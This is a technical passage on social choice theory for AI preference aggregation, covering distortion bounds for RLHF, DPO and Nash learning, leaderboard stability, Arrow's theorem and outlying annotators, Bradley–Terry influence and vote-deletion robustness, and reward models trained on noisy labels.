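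Real annotators are inconsistent, which can help because the win fraction then contains some information about strength of preference. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and person i prefers a to b with probability σ(s(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))), where the constant s measures how reliably people notice small differences. Someone who is almost indifferent then answers almost at random and has little influence on the win fraction.

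For two responses, this is enough to limit the loss. Suppose x has the higher win fraction. Someone who prefers y by an amount t raises y's win fraction above one half by at least t(σ(s) − ½), in proportion to their share of the population. Someone who prefers x by t lowers it by at most st/4, because s/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve. Since x is ahead, the total gain of those who prefer y can be at most

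$$\frac{s}{4\sigma(s)-2}$$

times the total gain of those who prefer x, and the distortion can't exceed this ratio. For large s, it is about s/2.

With s = 10, the limit is about 5. Suppose 31% of people value y at 1 and x at 0, while the other 69% value x at 0.1 and y at 0. The first group nearly always chooses y and the second chooses x 73% of the time, so x wins with just over half of the answers. Average utility is 0.31 for y and 0.069 for x, so the distortion is about 4.5.

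In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) extended this kind of analysis to many responses. They proved that Nash learning also has a worst-case distortion of about s/2 when s is large, and that no method can guarantee less. RLHF and DPO can reach a distortion of about s even when training can change the language model without restriction. When a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, their distortion can grow exponentially with s or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe Nash learning's welfare guarantees as optimal.

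This is a better reason to choose Nash learning than its agreement with majorities, because it quantifies a specific benefit. However, the bound depends on why people answer inconsistently. If annotators choose at random because they are tired or careless, their inconsistency doesn't show how much they care, and the bound no longer follows. The bound also requires that a utility of 1 mean the same for everyone. A better worst case doesn't imply a better average, and the worst case may be rare in practice.

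### Leaderboards and large minorities

In profile A, a maximal lottery never returns x, although 42% of people like x best. That may be unavoidable when everyone gets the same response, but a leaderboard can serve several groups at once because its users can try more than one model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) proposes a condition for this called *local stability*. The first k models on a leaderboard are locally stable if there is no other model that more than 1/k of users prefer to all k of them. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every k.

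Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry fitting returns the order of the 60%. The top three are a, b and c, but 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the permitted share is only a third. Moving f into the top three meets this limit.

Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same win fractions, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three is stable. No method that uses only win fractions can tell the two populations apart. To detect large minorities, a platform therefore has to collect several comparisons from the same user. The number of comparisons their method needs per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

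The method's proven guarantee is weak. When it selects a set of k models, the share of users who prefer some outside model to every model in the set is at most about 16/k. This bound restricts nothing until k exceeds 16. For a full ranking, the best guarantee is about four times weaker. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

The main experiment used the 20 highest-ranked models in a dataset of about 140,000 votes from LMArena. The method has to choose its own questions, so the researchers ran it on simulated users instead of existing votes. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories and gave each simulated user a random variation on one of these rankings. They set the amount of variation with a parameter φ, and higher values make users in the same category differ more.

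| Variation within categories | Where the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable | Where the new rankings were unstable |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | Top 4 and top 5 | Nowhere |
| φ = 0.5 | Top 5 | Nowhere |
| φ = 0.9 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

An unstable top five means that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred some lower-ranked model to all five. The simulation suggests that a single leaderboard can overlook a large group of users, but it doesn't measure how often that happens on LMArena. It assumes that people who ask about the same subject have similar tastes, and the violations disappear when that similarity is weak. Real users also ask about more than one subject.

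Local stability doesn't replace the majority conditions, because it doesn't determine which model should come first. With k = 1, it allows up to 100% of users to prefer another model to the one ranked first. In profile A, the rankings x, y, z and y, x, z both satisfy it, since only five people prefer z to both x and y. A platform could therefore choose the first model by majority and use local stability to decide which other models to place near the top.

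## Why Arrow's condition does not establish robustness to outliers

Whether Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives helps with outliers depends on the kind of outlier. Because an outlier sounds like an irrelevant alternative, a developer might assume that any rule satisfying the condition also ignores outliers. The developer could then reject Borda or Bradley–Terry fitting for failing the condition, and expect the replacement to withstand careless or hostile annotators.

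### Three kinds of outlier

An outlying alternative is a response unlike the others, such as a reply in the wrong language. Arrow's condition addresses this kind of outlier, because opinions of a response z, however odd it is, can't affect how the rule orders two other responses x and y. But the rule may still rank z itself strangely, and the condition applies only to a fixed list of responses. Keeping the order of x and y the same when z is added or removed requires deletion stability.

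An outlying score is an extreme number, such as a rating of 60 where other people gave 6. Converting ratings to rankings removes the problem, because a 60 and a 7 both place a response above one rated 6. This is a decision about which data to use, and a developer can make it with or without independence. Borda uses only rankings but fails Arrow's condition, while the mean satisfies the rating version of the condition but uses the size of every number. (Arrow's original condition does rule out magnitudes, but it also rules out using opinions of other responses, which has nothing to do with extreme scores.)

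An outlying annotator gives answers far from everyone else's, perhaps because they misread the instructions, clicked at random or wanted to sabotage the result. Arrow's condition requires the collective order of a and b to be the same in two profiles if each annotator ranks a and b the same way in both. If one annotator switches from preferring b to preferring a, the condition doesn't apply, so it allows any change in the collective order of a and b.

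In formal terms, a rule satisfies the condition if, for each pair, some function of the n annotators' preferences between those two gives the collective order:

$$F(R)|_{\{a,b\}}=f_{ab}\big(R_1|_{\{a,b\}},\dots,R_n|_{\{a,b\}}\big).$$

Arrow's condition limits the inputs to f_ab but doesn't restrict how f_ab combines them. Robustness to outlying annotators is a property of the function, because it depends on how many of the n inputs must change before the output does.

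### Rules that satisfy the condition but are not robust

If the rule copies annotator 7's ranking, f_ab returns its seventh input. The rule satisfies Arrow's condition, but a mistake by annotator 7 changes the result whatever the other 99 annotators think.

Under other rules, every annotator has this power. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, uses the example of parity. Suppose 101 annotators have no ties in their rankings, and the rule puts a above b when an odd number of them prefer a. The rule looks only at preferences between a and b, so it satisfies Arrow's condition. It also satisfies unanimity, since 101 is odd. Yet any single annotator can reverse the order of any pair by changing their mind about it, however lopsided the vote. (Like other non-dictatorial rules that satisfy these two conditions, it sometimes returns a cycle.)

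Mean ratings show the same gap in the rating version of the condition. Suppose five annotators rate two responses, and somebody then types 60 instead of 6:

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| x: 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.8 | 7 |
| y: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| y after the error: 5, 5, 6, 6, 60 | 16.4 | 6 |

The error reverses the order of the means but leaves both medians unchanged. The mean and the median both satisfy the rating version of Arrow's condition, so the condition can't explain why only the median withstands the error.

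Restricting ratings to a scale from 0 to 10 would prevent this reversal, since raising a 6 to 10 only lifts y's mean to 6.4. But the annotator who gave x an 8 could still lower that rating to 0, which would cut x's mean to 5.2 and put y ahead. The same change would reduce x's median to 6 and produce a tie. A single annotator can therefore affect the median too, although an extreme rating moves it no further than a moderately low one would.

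### Ballots needed to reverse a pair

Borda fails Arrow's condition, but it limits how much each annotator can change a score. Changing one of n ballots changes each win fraction by at most 1/n. A Borda score is an average of win fractions, so it also changes by at most 1/n. With 100 annotators, none of them can move any response's score by more than 0.01, however extreme their opinions.

One way to compare rules is to count how many ballots would have to change to reverse a result. In profile B, 42 annotators rank x, y, z, 53 rank y, x, z, and five rank z, y, x. Suppose somebody wants x to finish strictly above y, and any dictator is among the 58 annotators who prefer y to x.

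| Rule | Arrow's condition | Current result | Ballots to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Satisfies | y above x on the dictator's ballot | 1 |
| Borda | Fails | y leads by 153 points to 137 | 6 |
| Pairwise majority | Satisfies | y leads by 58 votes to 42 | 9 |

Under dictatorship, changing the dictator's ballot is enough.

Under Borda, y leads by 16 points. The most effective change replaces a ballot that puts y one place above x with the ranking x, z, y. The ballot then gives x a lead of two points instead of y a lead of one, a swing of three. Five such changes leave y ahead by one point, and a sixth puts x ahead by 143 to 141.

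Under pairwise majority, each changed ballot moves one vote from y to x. Eight changes produce a 50–50 tie, and a ninth gives x a 51–49 majority.

The rules that take the fewest and the most changed ballots to overturn both satisfy Arrow's condition, while the rule in between fails it. Majority rule is also not always harder to overturn than Borda. Suppose 51 annotators rank y, z, x and 49 rank x, y, z. Changing two ballots reverses the majority between x and y. Borda puts y ahead of x by 151 points to 98, and changing a ballot from y, z, x to x, z, y shifts the difference by four points, the most one ballot can, so a reversal takes 14 ballots. The number of ballots needed depends on the size of the lead and on how much one ballot can change it.

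### What Arrow's theorem implies

Many developers also want the rule to return a consistent ranking for every possible profile and to respect unanimous preferences. By Arrow's theorem, if there are three or more alternatives, a developer who combines these requirements with independence, hoping to resist outlying annotators, gets a rule that a single annotator controls. Gibbard's oligarchies are little better, because one member can turn a strict collective preference into a tie by changing their ballot.

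Dropping unanimity instead allows slightly more rules. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) describes every rule that satisfies independence and always returns a ranking when no annotator's ranking contains ties. Each such rule divides the alternatives into tiers whose order never changes. Within a tier of three or more alternatives, it follows one annotator's ranking or the reverse of that ranking. Within a tier of two, it can use any function of the annotators' preferences between those two alternatives, including majority vote.

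For example, a rule could always put z last and decide between x and y by majority. Reversing x and y in profile B would still take nine ballots. The rule might suit a developer who has three responses, one of which breaks a safety rule and should come last whatever annotators think. But it violates unanimity, and it stops working when three acceptable responses remain, because the developer would have to fix one response's place in advance or let one annotator rank all three.

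Keeping pairwise majority and accepting occasional cycles may not produce a clear group of top responses either. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that Arrow's conditions other than transitivity lead to a cycle through every alternative. In a profile with such a cycle, the collective preference does not separate the good responses from the bad.

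### When cycles only need to be rare

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a non-dictatorial rule satisfying independence and unanimity fails to produce a ranking for at least one profile. With three alternatives and 100 annotators, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles without ties, so a rule that fails on one of them would almost never fail in practice. If such a rule also gave every annotator little power, a developer could have independence, robustness and a nearly guaranteed ranking. Since 2002, mathematicians have shown that this combination is impossible when annotators choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random.

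Gil Kalai's argument, which Mossel's survey sets out, starts with three questions: does an annotator prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a? Code each yes as +1 and each no as −1. No consistent ranking gives the same answer to all three. Suppose the rule applies the same function f to each question, and let u, v and w be the three collective answers. They form a cycle exactly when they are all equal. The expression

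$$\tfrac14(1+uv+vw+wu)$$

is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise, so its average over random profiles is the probability of a cycle. By symmetry, the three products have the same average, which gives

$$P(\text{cycle})=\tfrac14\big(1+3\,E[uv]\big).$$

A cycle is therefore impossible only if E[uv] is −1/3. A dictatorship has this value because the collective answers are one annotator's answers, whose three pairwise products always add up to −1, so it never produces a cycle. For majority rule with a large group, E[uv] is about −0.216, and cycles occur about 8.8% of the time. If f gives each side of a question an even chance, E[uv] can be −1/3 only when the collective answers are always a dictator's answers or always the reverse of them.

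The approximate theorems show that a rule that rarely returns cycles must be close to one that never does. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, found nearly the best possible relationship between the probability of a cycle and the distance from a rule that never returns one. In the table, ε is the share of profiles on which the rule may differ from one that never returns a cycle, and C is a constant that can differ from row to row. The last column gives a probability of cycles low enough to guarantee, for three alternatives, that the rule differs on at most a share ε of profiles.

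| Result | Rules covered | Assumed preferences | Probability of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai, 2002 | Three alternatives, with each side of every pair equally likely to win | Independent and uniform | Cε |
| Mossel, 2009 | Any number of alternatives | Independent and uniform, or any independent distribution that gives a ranking and its reverse equal, positive probability | exp(−C/ε²¹) for uniform preferences |
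| Keller, 2010 | Any number of alternatives | Independent and uniform | Cε³ |

In Kalai's case, the nearby rule is a dictatorship. In the other two cases, it can be any of the tiered rules described above, such as one that always puts z last. None of these theorems gives a useful number for a real group of annotators. With ε = 0.1, Mossel's original bound is exp(−C × 10²¹), and Keller acknowledges that the constant in the improved bound is extremely small.

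One can also require a consistent ranking and let independence fail occasionally. *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) does this with a different independence condition, under which an alternative's collective position may depend only on the positions that people give it. If the total rate of violations is at most ε, the rule agrees with a constant ranking or a dictatorial one except on a share of profiles proportional to m⁸ε, where m is the number of alternatives. The dictatorial rule may rearrange the dictator's ranking in a fixed way. With ten alternatives, m⁸ is 100 million, so this result too is mainly of theoretical interest.

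#### How much depends on the assumed preferences

Uniform random preferences describe most annotators poorly, because they imply an even expected split on every pair of alternatives. Mossel's extension to other distributions also implies this even split, since it requires each ranking to be as likely as its reverse.

Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, report a later extension to any distribution in which annotators choose independently and every ranking is possible. This extension does not rule out majority rule when opinion is clear. Suppose 58% of a population prefer y to x and 95% prefer each of them to z. With 1,001 annotators drawn at random, majority rule returns y, x, z almost every time, so it counts as close to a rule that always returns y, x, z, which the theorem allows. Majority rule is very robust here because the majorities are wide. Borda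 also returns y, x, z almost every time, so independence makes hardly any difference.

Koehler and Mossel drop the assumption that people choose independently. In their main model, profiles with more disagreements between pairs of people are less likely, and a parameter β sets how much less. At β = 0, people choose independently, and majority rule with three alternatives produces a cycle 8.8% of the time in a large group. At β = 0.5 their formula gives 3.9%, and at β = 0.75 the probability reaches zero. Above 0.75, it becomes exponentially small as the group grows. Below 0.75, every rule that satisfies Arrow's condition still has a non-negligible chance of a cycle unless it is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same alternative first or last.

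In a second model, each person influences only one other, and the risk of a cycle does not disappear at any fixed β. This suggests that a strong tendency towards a shared view across the whole group would avoid cycles, but a few annotators copying their neighbours would not. Annotators usually work separately, so the model probably fits them less well than it fits public voters who discuss the options.

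### Random errors and powerful annotators

The calculation behind Kalai's argument also applies to recording errors. Suppose people's preferences between two alternatives are independent coin flips, and a faulty system records each answer wrongly with probability 1%. Under dictatorship, errors change the result 1% of the time. Under majority rule with a large group, Mossel's formula gives about 6.4%, because coin flips often produce nearly even splits that a few errors can reverse. Among rules that give both sides an even chance, dictatorship is the most stable against this kind of error. Mossel writes that "if we want to maximize robustness, then a dictator should decide", but calls the result a little unnatural.

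The result depends on errors being spread evenly over everyone. Mossel also defines an annotator's *influence* as the probability that their answer would decide the result when everyone else answers at random. A dictator has an influence of 1, and everyone else has an influence of 0. Under majority rule with 101 annotators, each person has an influence of about 0.08, which falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the group's size. Although a dictatorship's result is hard to change by accident, a saboteur can therefore change it by reaching only the dictator.

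If a developer insists that no annotator have much influence, majority rule is the best choice by this measure. The "Majority is Stablest" theorem shows that, among rules that give both sides an even chance and every annotator little influence, none can be noticeably more stable than majority rule with a large group.

Majority rule becomes more robust to errors than dictatorship when the majority is clear. In profile B, 58 people prefer y to x. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that errors give x a majority is less than one in 100 million, while a dictator's answer is still wrong 1% of the time.

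### Where the condition does protect

Under Arrow's condition, an annotator can affect the order of x and y only by changing their own preference between the two, but the condition doesn't limit how much effect that change can have. Under Borda, the 42 people in profile B who already prefer x can help it further by moving y below z. Each ballot changed from x, y, z to x, z, y takes a point from y, so if 17 people do this, x overtakes y by 137 points to 136, although nobody has changed their preference between the two. Under pairwise majority, those 17 changes would not affect the order of x and y, and neither would honest mistakes about where to rank z.

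According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when critics raised this weakness of Borda's scheme, he is said to have replied that he intended it for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that voting methods should satisfy Arrow's condition because of this weakness. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner from people's rankings, and lets at least three alternatives win, is either a dictatorship or sometimes gives somebody an incentive to misreport. Pairwise majority is exempt from their theorem only because it sometimes has no winner.

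The protection is worth more when the list is long. In the earlier Borda example with ten responses, 11 ballots with x first and y last outweighed 89 that ranked y immediately above x. With m alternatives, each such ballot gives x a lead of m − 1 points, so k of them out of 100 put x ahead when

$$k(m-1)>100-k,\qquad\text{that is, when } k>\frac{100}{m}.$$

Under Borda, a saboteur would have to change 34 of the 100 ballots to reverse the result with three alternatives, but only one with 101 alternatives. Under pairwise majority, it takes 51 ballots however many alternatives there are. Few people would rank 101 responses, but even a list of ten gives an outlying annotator much more power under Borda than under majority rule. Each person's effect is still limited to 1/n, but the lead gets smaller as the list gets longer, so fewer ballots can overturn it.

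#### Majority rule on restricted preferences

When preferences are single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd, pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's condition, always returns a ranking and gives no annotator special power. Suppose five people want replies of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words, and each likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal. A majority prefers 200 words, the median ideal, to any other length. If the last person wants 3,000 words instead, the majority's choice stays at 200, while the average ideal rises from 200 to 740. Pairwise majority satisfies independence and resists an extreme annotator in this example, but the resistance comes from using the median, not from independence.

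An outlying annotator may also break the single-peakedness restriction by ranking the responses in an order that doesn't fit the line. The effect depends on the size of the majorities. In profile B, which is single-peaked, a cycle would require a majority to prefer z to x or to y. Only five people now prefer z to either of them, so at least 46 ballots would have to change.

Profile A is much more fragile, even though majority rule returns the same ranking, y, x, z. The majority for y over z is only 53 to 47. If four of the people who rank y, x, z change to z, y, x, then z beats y by 51 to 49. But y still beats x by 58 to 42, and x still beats z by 91 to 9, so the majorities form a cycle. Reversing x and y in profile A takes nine changed ballots, but four are enough to leave the developer with no ranking. Anyone who relies on majority rule should therefore check how many changed ballots would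 create a cycle, as well as how many would reverse the pair they care about.

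## Measuring robustness to outlying annotators

Arrow's condition restricts which preferences a rule may use, but not how far one person's answers can move the result. A developer who wants to limit the damage from careless or hostile annotators has to measure that damage directly. Statisticians have two standard measures for this. *Influence* is how far removing or changing one piece of data moves an estimate. The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data someone must change to force an arbitrary result.

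If the worry is about people, the piece of data should be a person, not a comparison. Somebody who answered 500 questions can do more harm than somebody who answered five. The developer should remove all of one annotator's answers, refit the scores, and record how much the gap between two alternatives changes. (Mossel's influence, described earlier, is an average over random profiles, whereas this one concerns a particular dataset.)

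### Breakdown points for rankings

On a scale with no upper limit, one absurd rating can push a mean as high as anyone likes, so the mean of n ratings has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median's is about one half. In a ranking, nothing can run off to infinity, because the worst that can happen to a response is last place. The harm is a reversed order, which comes in degrees. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore replace the single number with a *breakdown function*:

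$$\varepsilon^*(\delta)=\inf\big\{\varepsilon:\ d\big(F(P),F(Q)\big)\ge\delta\ \text{ for some } Q \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } P\big\}.$$

Here P and Q are profiles that differ in at most a fraction ε of the ballots, and d is the fraction of pairs that the two collective rankings order differently. The function gives the smallest fraction of ballots that must change to reverse a fraction δ of the pairs.

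Profile A is a good test. In it, 42 annotators rank x, z, y; 53 rank y, x, z; and five rank z, y, x. The table includes a rule from *Robust Voting* (Bassett and Persky, 1999) that uses each alternative's median place instead of Borda's average place.

| Rule | Ranking of profile A | Ballots to reverse one pair or more | Two pairs or more | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | x, y, z | 7 | 29 | 29 |
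| Kemeny | y, x, z | 6 | 6 | 46 |
| Median place | y, x, z | 8 | 8 | 45 |

Under Kemeny, if six people switch their rankings from y, x, z to x, z, y, the majorities form a cycle: y beats x by 52 to 48, x beats z by 95 to 5, and z beats y by 53 to 47. Kemeny drops the narrowest majority, y over x, so y falls from first place to last. Under Borda, seven changed ballots put y ahead of x by 125 points to 123, but z is so far behind that any further damage takes 29 changed ballots. Of the three rules, Borda therefore takes the most changed ballots to damage moderately and the fewest to reverse completely.

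Goibert and colleagues report a similar pattern. In one example with four alternatives, changing less than 5% of the ballots reversed more than half of the pairs under Kemeny, and no rule was the most robust at every level of damage. They plot only a lower bound for Borda, so the comparison with Borda is incomplete.

#### What the median protects

Bassett and Persky favour median places because the median has a high breakdown point, but a single annotator can still reverse the order of two medians. Suppose 101 annotators rate two responses from 0 to 10. All of them give y a 6, while 51 give x a 9 and 50 give x a 5. The median for x is 9. If one of the 51 changes their rating to 5, the median drops to 5 and y moves ahead. The mean for x starts at 7.02, and no single annotator can push it below 6.93, so x would stay ahead. The median is fragile here because the ratings of x form two separate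 groups and the middle rating is at the edge of the gap between them.

Median places also follow the majority only in a particular sense. Bassett and Persky prove that, among methods that satisfy a certain majority condition, median places are the only monotonic one, meaning that moving an alternative up never counts against it. But *Figure Skating and the Theory of Social Choice*, which examines a scoring rule based on median places, finds it completely at odds with another majority principle, an extension of Condorcet's. Five annotators are enough to produce a conflict. Suppose they rank four responses as follows:

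| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y, x, v, w |
| 2 | y, x, w, v |
| 3 | x, v, y, w |
| 4 | x, w, y, v |
| 5 | v, w, y, x |

In pairwise comparisons, y beats each of the others three to two, but its median rank is third, while x's is second.

### The influence of one comparison on a Bradley–Terry fit

Let p be the probability that the fitted model gives to a recorded answer that a is better than b. The derivative of that comparison's loss is −(1 − p) with respect to a's score and 1 − p with respect to b's. An answer with p near 1 therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, and no answer adds more than 1 in magnitude to either derivative, however small p is. This bound makes Bradley–Terry fitting similar to Borda and unlike a mean of unlimited ratings.

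However, how far the scores move also depends on how firmly the other comparisons hold them in place. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures this firmness, and let e_a be the vector with a 1 in a's position and zeros elsewhere. To a first approximation, removing the comparison changes the lead of x over y by

$$-(1-p)\,(e_x-e_y)^{\top}H^{+}(e_a-e_b).$$

(H⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, which one needs because adding a constant to every score changes nothing.)

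With only two alternatives, one can check the formula by hand. If alternative a has won A comparisons and lost B, its fitted lead is log(A/B), and the formula predicts that removing one win lowers it by about 1/A. If a has won 95 and lost five, removing one win lowers its lead by 0.01, while removing one loss (an upset) raises it by 0.22, about 20 times as much.

#### Rarely compared alternatives

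The matrix H can be interpreted as an electrical network in which each alternative is a junction and each comparison is a wire with a resistance of one ohm. The *effective resistance* between x and y is the resistance of the whole network measured between those two junctions. If x has been compared with z 100 times, y has been compared with z four times, and x has never been compared with y, the resistance between x and y is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26. More comparisons of x with z can never bring it below 0.25.

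Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that this quantity controls the error in a fitted lead. When the true scores lie within a bounded range and the network is well enough connected, the error for every pair is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{R\log m}+\frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda},$$

where R is the effective resistance between the two alternatives, m is the number of alternatives, and λ measures how well the whole network hangs together.

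If each wire conducts p(1 − p) instead of 1, the effective resistance between x and y also limits how much any single comparison can affect the lead of x over y. The comparison's approximate influence is at most (1 − p) times that resistance. A new model with a dozen votes has a high resistance to everything else on the leaderboard, so each of those votes can change its score by a large amount.

A single comparison can have unlimited influence on the fitted scores. Han and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every alternative to every other. If an alternative has won only one comparison, removing that comparison sends its score towards minus infinity. A small penalty on scores far from zero prevents this.

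#### Extreme features

When the reward is a linear function of features, the pull of a comparison is 1 − p multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features, which may be very large. Suppose a developer fits a single number, the reward per 100 words, to 100 comparisons. The responses in each differ by 100 words, and annotators choose the longer one 60 times. The best fit is 0.41, so longer responses get a higher reward. Now add one comparison in which a faulty response is 5,000 words longer than the other and the annotator sensibly rejects it. That one answer changes the best fit to −0.03, so shorter responses get a higher reward. Limiting how far any feature can vary would reduce this leverage.

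### Dropping votes from leaderboards

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the top of a leaderboard. Nobody can try every subset of 57,477 votes, so they used the influence approximation. They took two models with close scores, calculated how much each vote in the dataset supported the leader, deleted the votes that supported it most, and refitted the scores exactly. Because of the refit, the reversals they report are certain, but the method may overlook even smaller sets of votes. (The influence formula printed in their appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which doesn't affect the exact refits.)

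The last column of the table uses ranks based on confidence intervals, which LMArena also publishes. Under that scheme, one model ranks below another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several can share first place.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Deletions with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
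| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | not tested |

On Chatbot Arena, both deleted votes were losses by one preview version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting them moved it from second to first, above another preview version. The formula selects upsets like these because they have a low probability under the fitted model. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five, by swapping fifth and sixth place.

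Accidental data loss is much less dangerous. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On each of the other datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100.

The two leading models had nearly equal scores, so it is reasonable to conclude that the votes never established which was better. Confidence intervals partly address this by allowing ties, and they raise the number of deletions needed to change the result from two to 29. On Search Arena, however, the number falls, because Huang and colleagues count it as a change when another model joins the tie for first.

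They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, and rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

The experiment also measures the influence of votes rather than voters. A saboteur can't delete other people's votes, so the number of votes one must add is more relevant to an attack. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings.

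### Training reward models on wrong labels

Random errors are less harmful than one might expect. Suppose each recorded answer has a probability ε of being the wrong way round. A true win fraction p then becomes

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Every win fraction moves towards one half, but none crosses it as long as ε is below one half. Borda scores shrink in the same way, so with enough data the Borda ranking stays the same. The Bradley–Terry ranking also stays the same when every alternative has a free score and all pairs are compared equally often.

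Experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions (2026)* trained reward models on the public HH-RLHF dataset after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong. For a model with two billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%. Accuracy in choosing between responses fell less than the gap did. The formula predicts this, because dilution shrinks every lead before it reverses any. If a model fitted the win fractions exactly, a small lead would halve at 25% wrong labels, and the lead from a 95–5 split would halve at about 15%. The larger model's gap halved at a higher share of wrong labels than this simple account allows.

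*Beyond Binary Preferences (2026)* replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. The reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532 with 100%. These percentages aren't comparable with swap rates because a random label has the right direction about half the time, so randomizing 50% of labels is roughly like swapping 25%.

The same distinction matters for *PaTaRM (2025)*, which reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model fell to random performance when half the labels were swapped, while its own method held up much better. The paper attributes the collapse to fitting contradictory labels with one score. But randomly swapping half of all binary labels removes all their information about which response was better, so the other method's above-chance accuracy must have come from its base model or its written grading criteria.

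Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. In profile A, 58% of people prefer y to x. Swapping 20% of the answers at random leaves y with 55%. But if x is longer and careless annotators turn a fifth of the votes for y into votes for the longer response, y gets only 46% and the order reverses. *Learning Where It Matters (2026)* is one of the few studies to compare random swaps with swaps that depend on length. Random errors can also produce a pattern in a model's scores. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, so a model trained on noise still tended to score longer responses higher.

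### Remedies and what they assume

Each remedy works for a particular kind of bad data, and only up to some share of it:

| Remedy | Share of bad data | Kind of bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious annotators | Under half of annotators | Anything, including collusion, if all the others share one Bradley–Terry model |
| Correcting the loss | A known share of labels, under half | Random swaps, equally likely in every comparison |
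| Symmetric loss | An unknown share of labels, under half | Random swaps, equally likely in every comparison |
| Filtering inconsistent pairs | Under a quarter of each alternative's pairs, and less for the fast method | Anything, if all other pairs fit one Bradley–Terry model |
| Ties between close alternatives | No fixed limit | Anything, but the ranking becomes less informative |

#### Weighting and removing annotators

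The simplest precaution is to give each annotator the same total weight, however many questions they answered. A developer who believes that each question has a right answer can also weight votes by accuracy. If annotators make independent errors, the best weight for the vote of someone who is right with probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). This is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, and zero for someone who flips a coin.

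Weights of this kind offer little protection against people who coordinate. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, assume that the bad annotators know the algorithm, the true scores and everyone else's votes. Their method works as follows:

1. For each alternative, choose k annotators at random and have each of them compare it with the same set of opponents.
2. Assign a plus or a minus to each opponent and add up each annotator's answers with those signs.
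3. Mark every annotator whose total is far from the median total.
4. If there are more marked annotators than chance would produce among honest ones, remove them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every pattern of signs, since colluders may vote normally against most opponents and concentrate on a few.
6. Compute scores from the remaining votes.

With enough comparisons, the error shrinks towards zero as long as the share of bad annotators stays below half by some fixed margin. The proven bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. If the strongest alternative is twice as strong as the weakest, the bound guarantees an error below 100% only when every alternative is compared with millions of others. The method also needs each annotator to answer many related questions, so it can't work on a dataset where most annotators answer only one.

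Datar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed for all true scores with probability above one half when at least half of the annotators are dishonest. If two equally large groups each vote consistently for a different set of scores, the votes don't indicate which group is honest.

#### Modelling errors in the loss

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* describes Robust DPO, which corrects the loss for a known rate of swapped labels. Let ℓ(a, b) be the ordinary loss for an answer that a is better than b. The corrected loss is

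$$\tilde\ell(a,b)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(a,b)-\varepsilon\,\ell(b,a)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the true answer is a, the developer records it correctly with probability 1 − ε and records the opposite with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the ℓ(b, a) terms and leaves ℓ(a, b), so on average the developer minimises the loss that clean labels would have given. At ε = ½ the denominator is zero and the method fails, because the recorded answer then carries no information about the true one.

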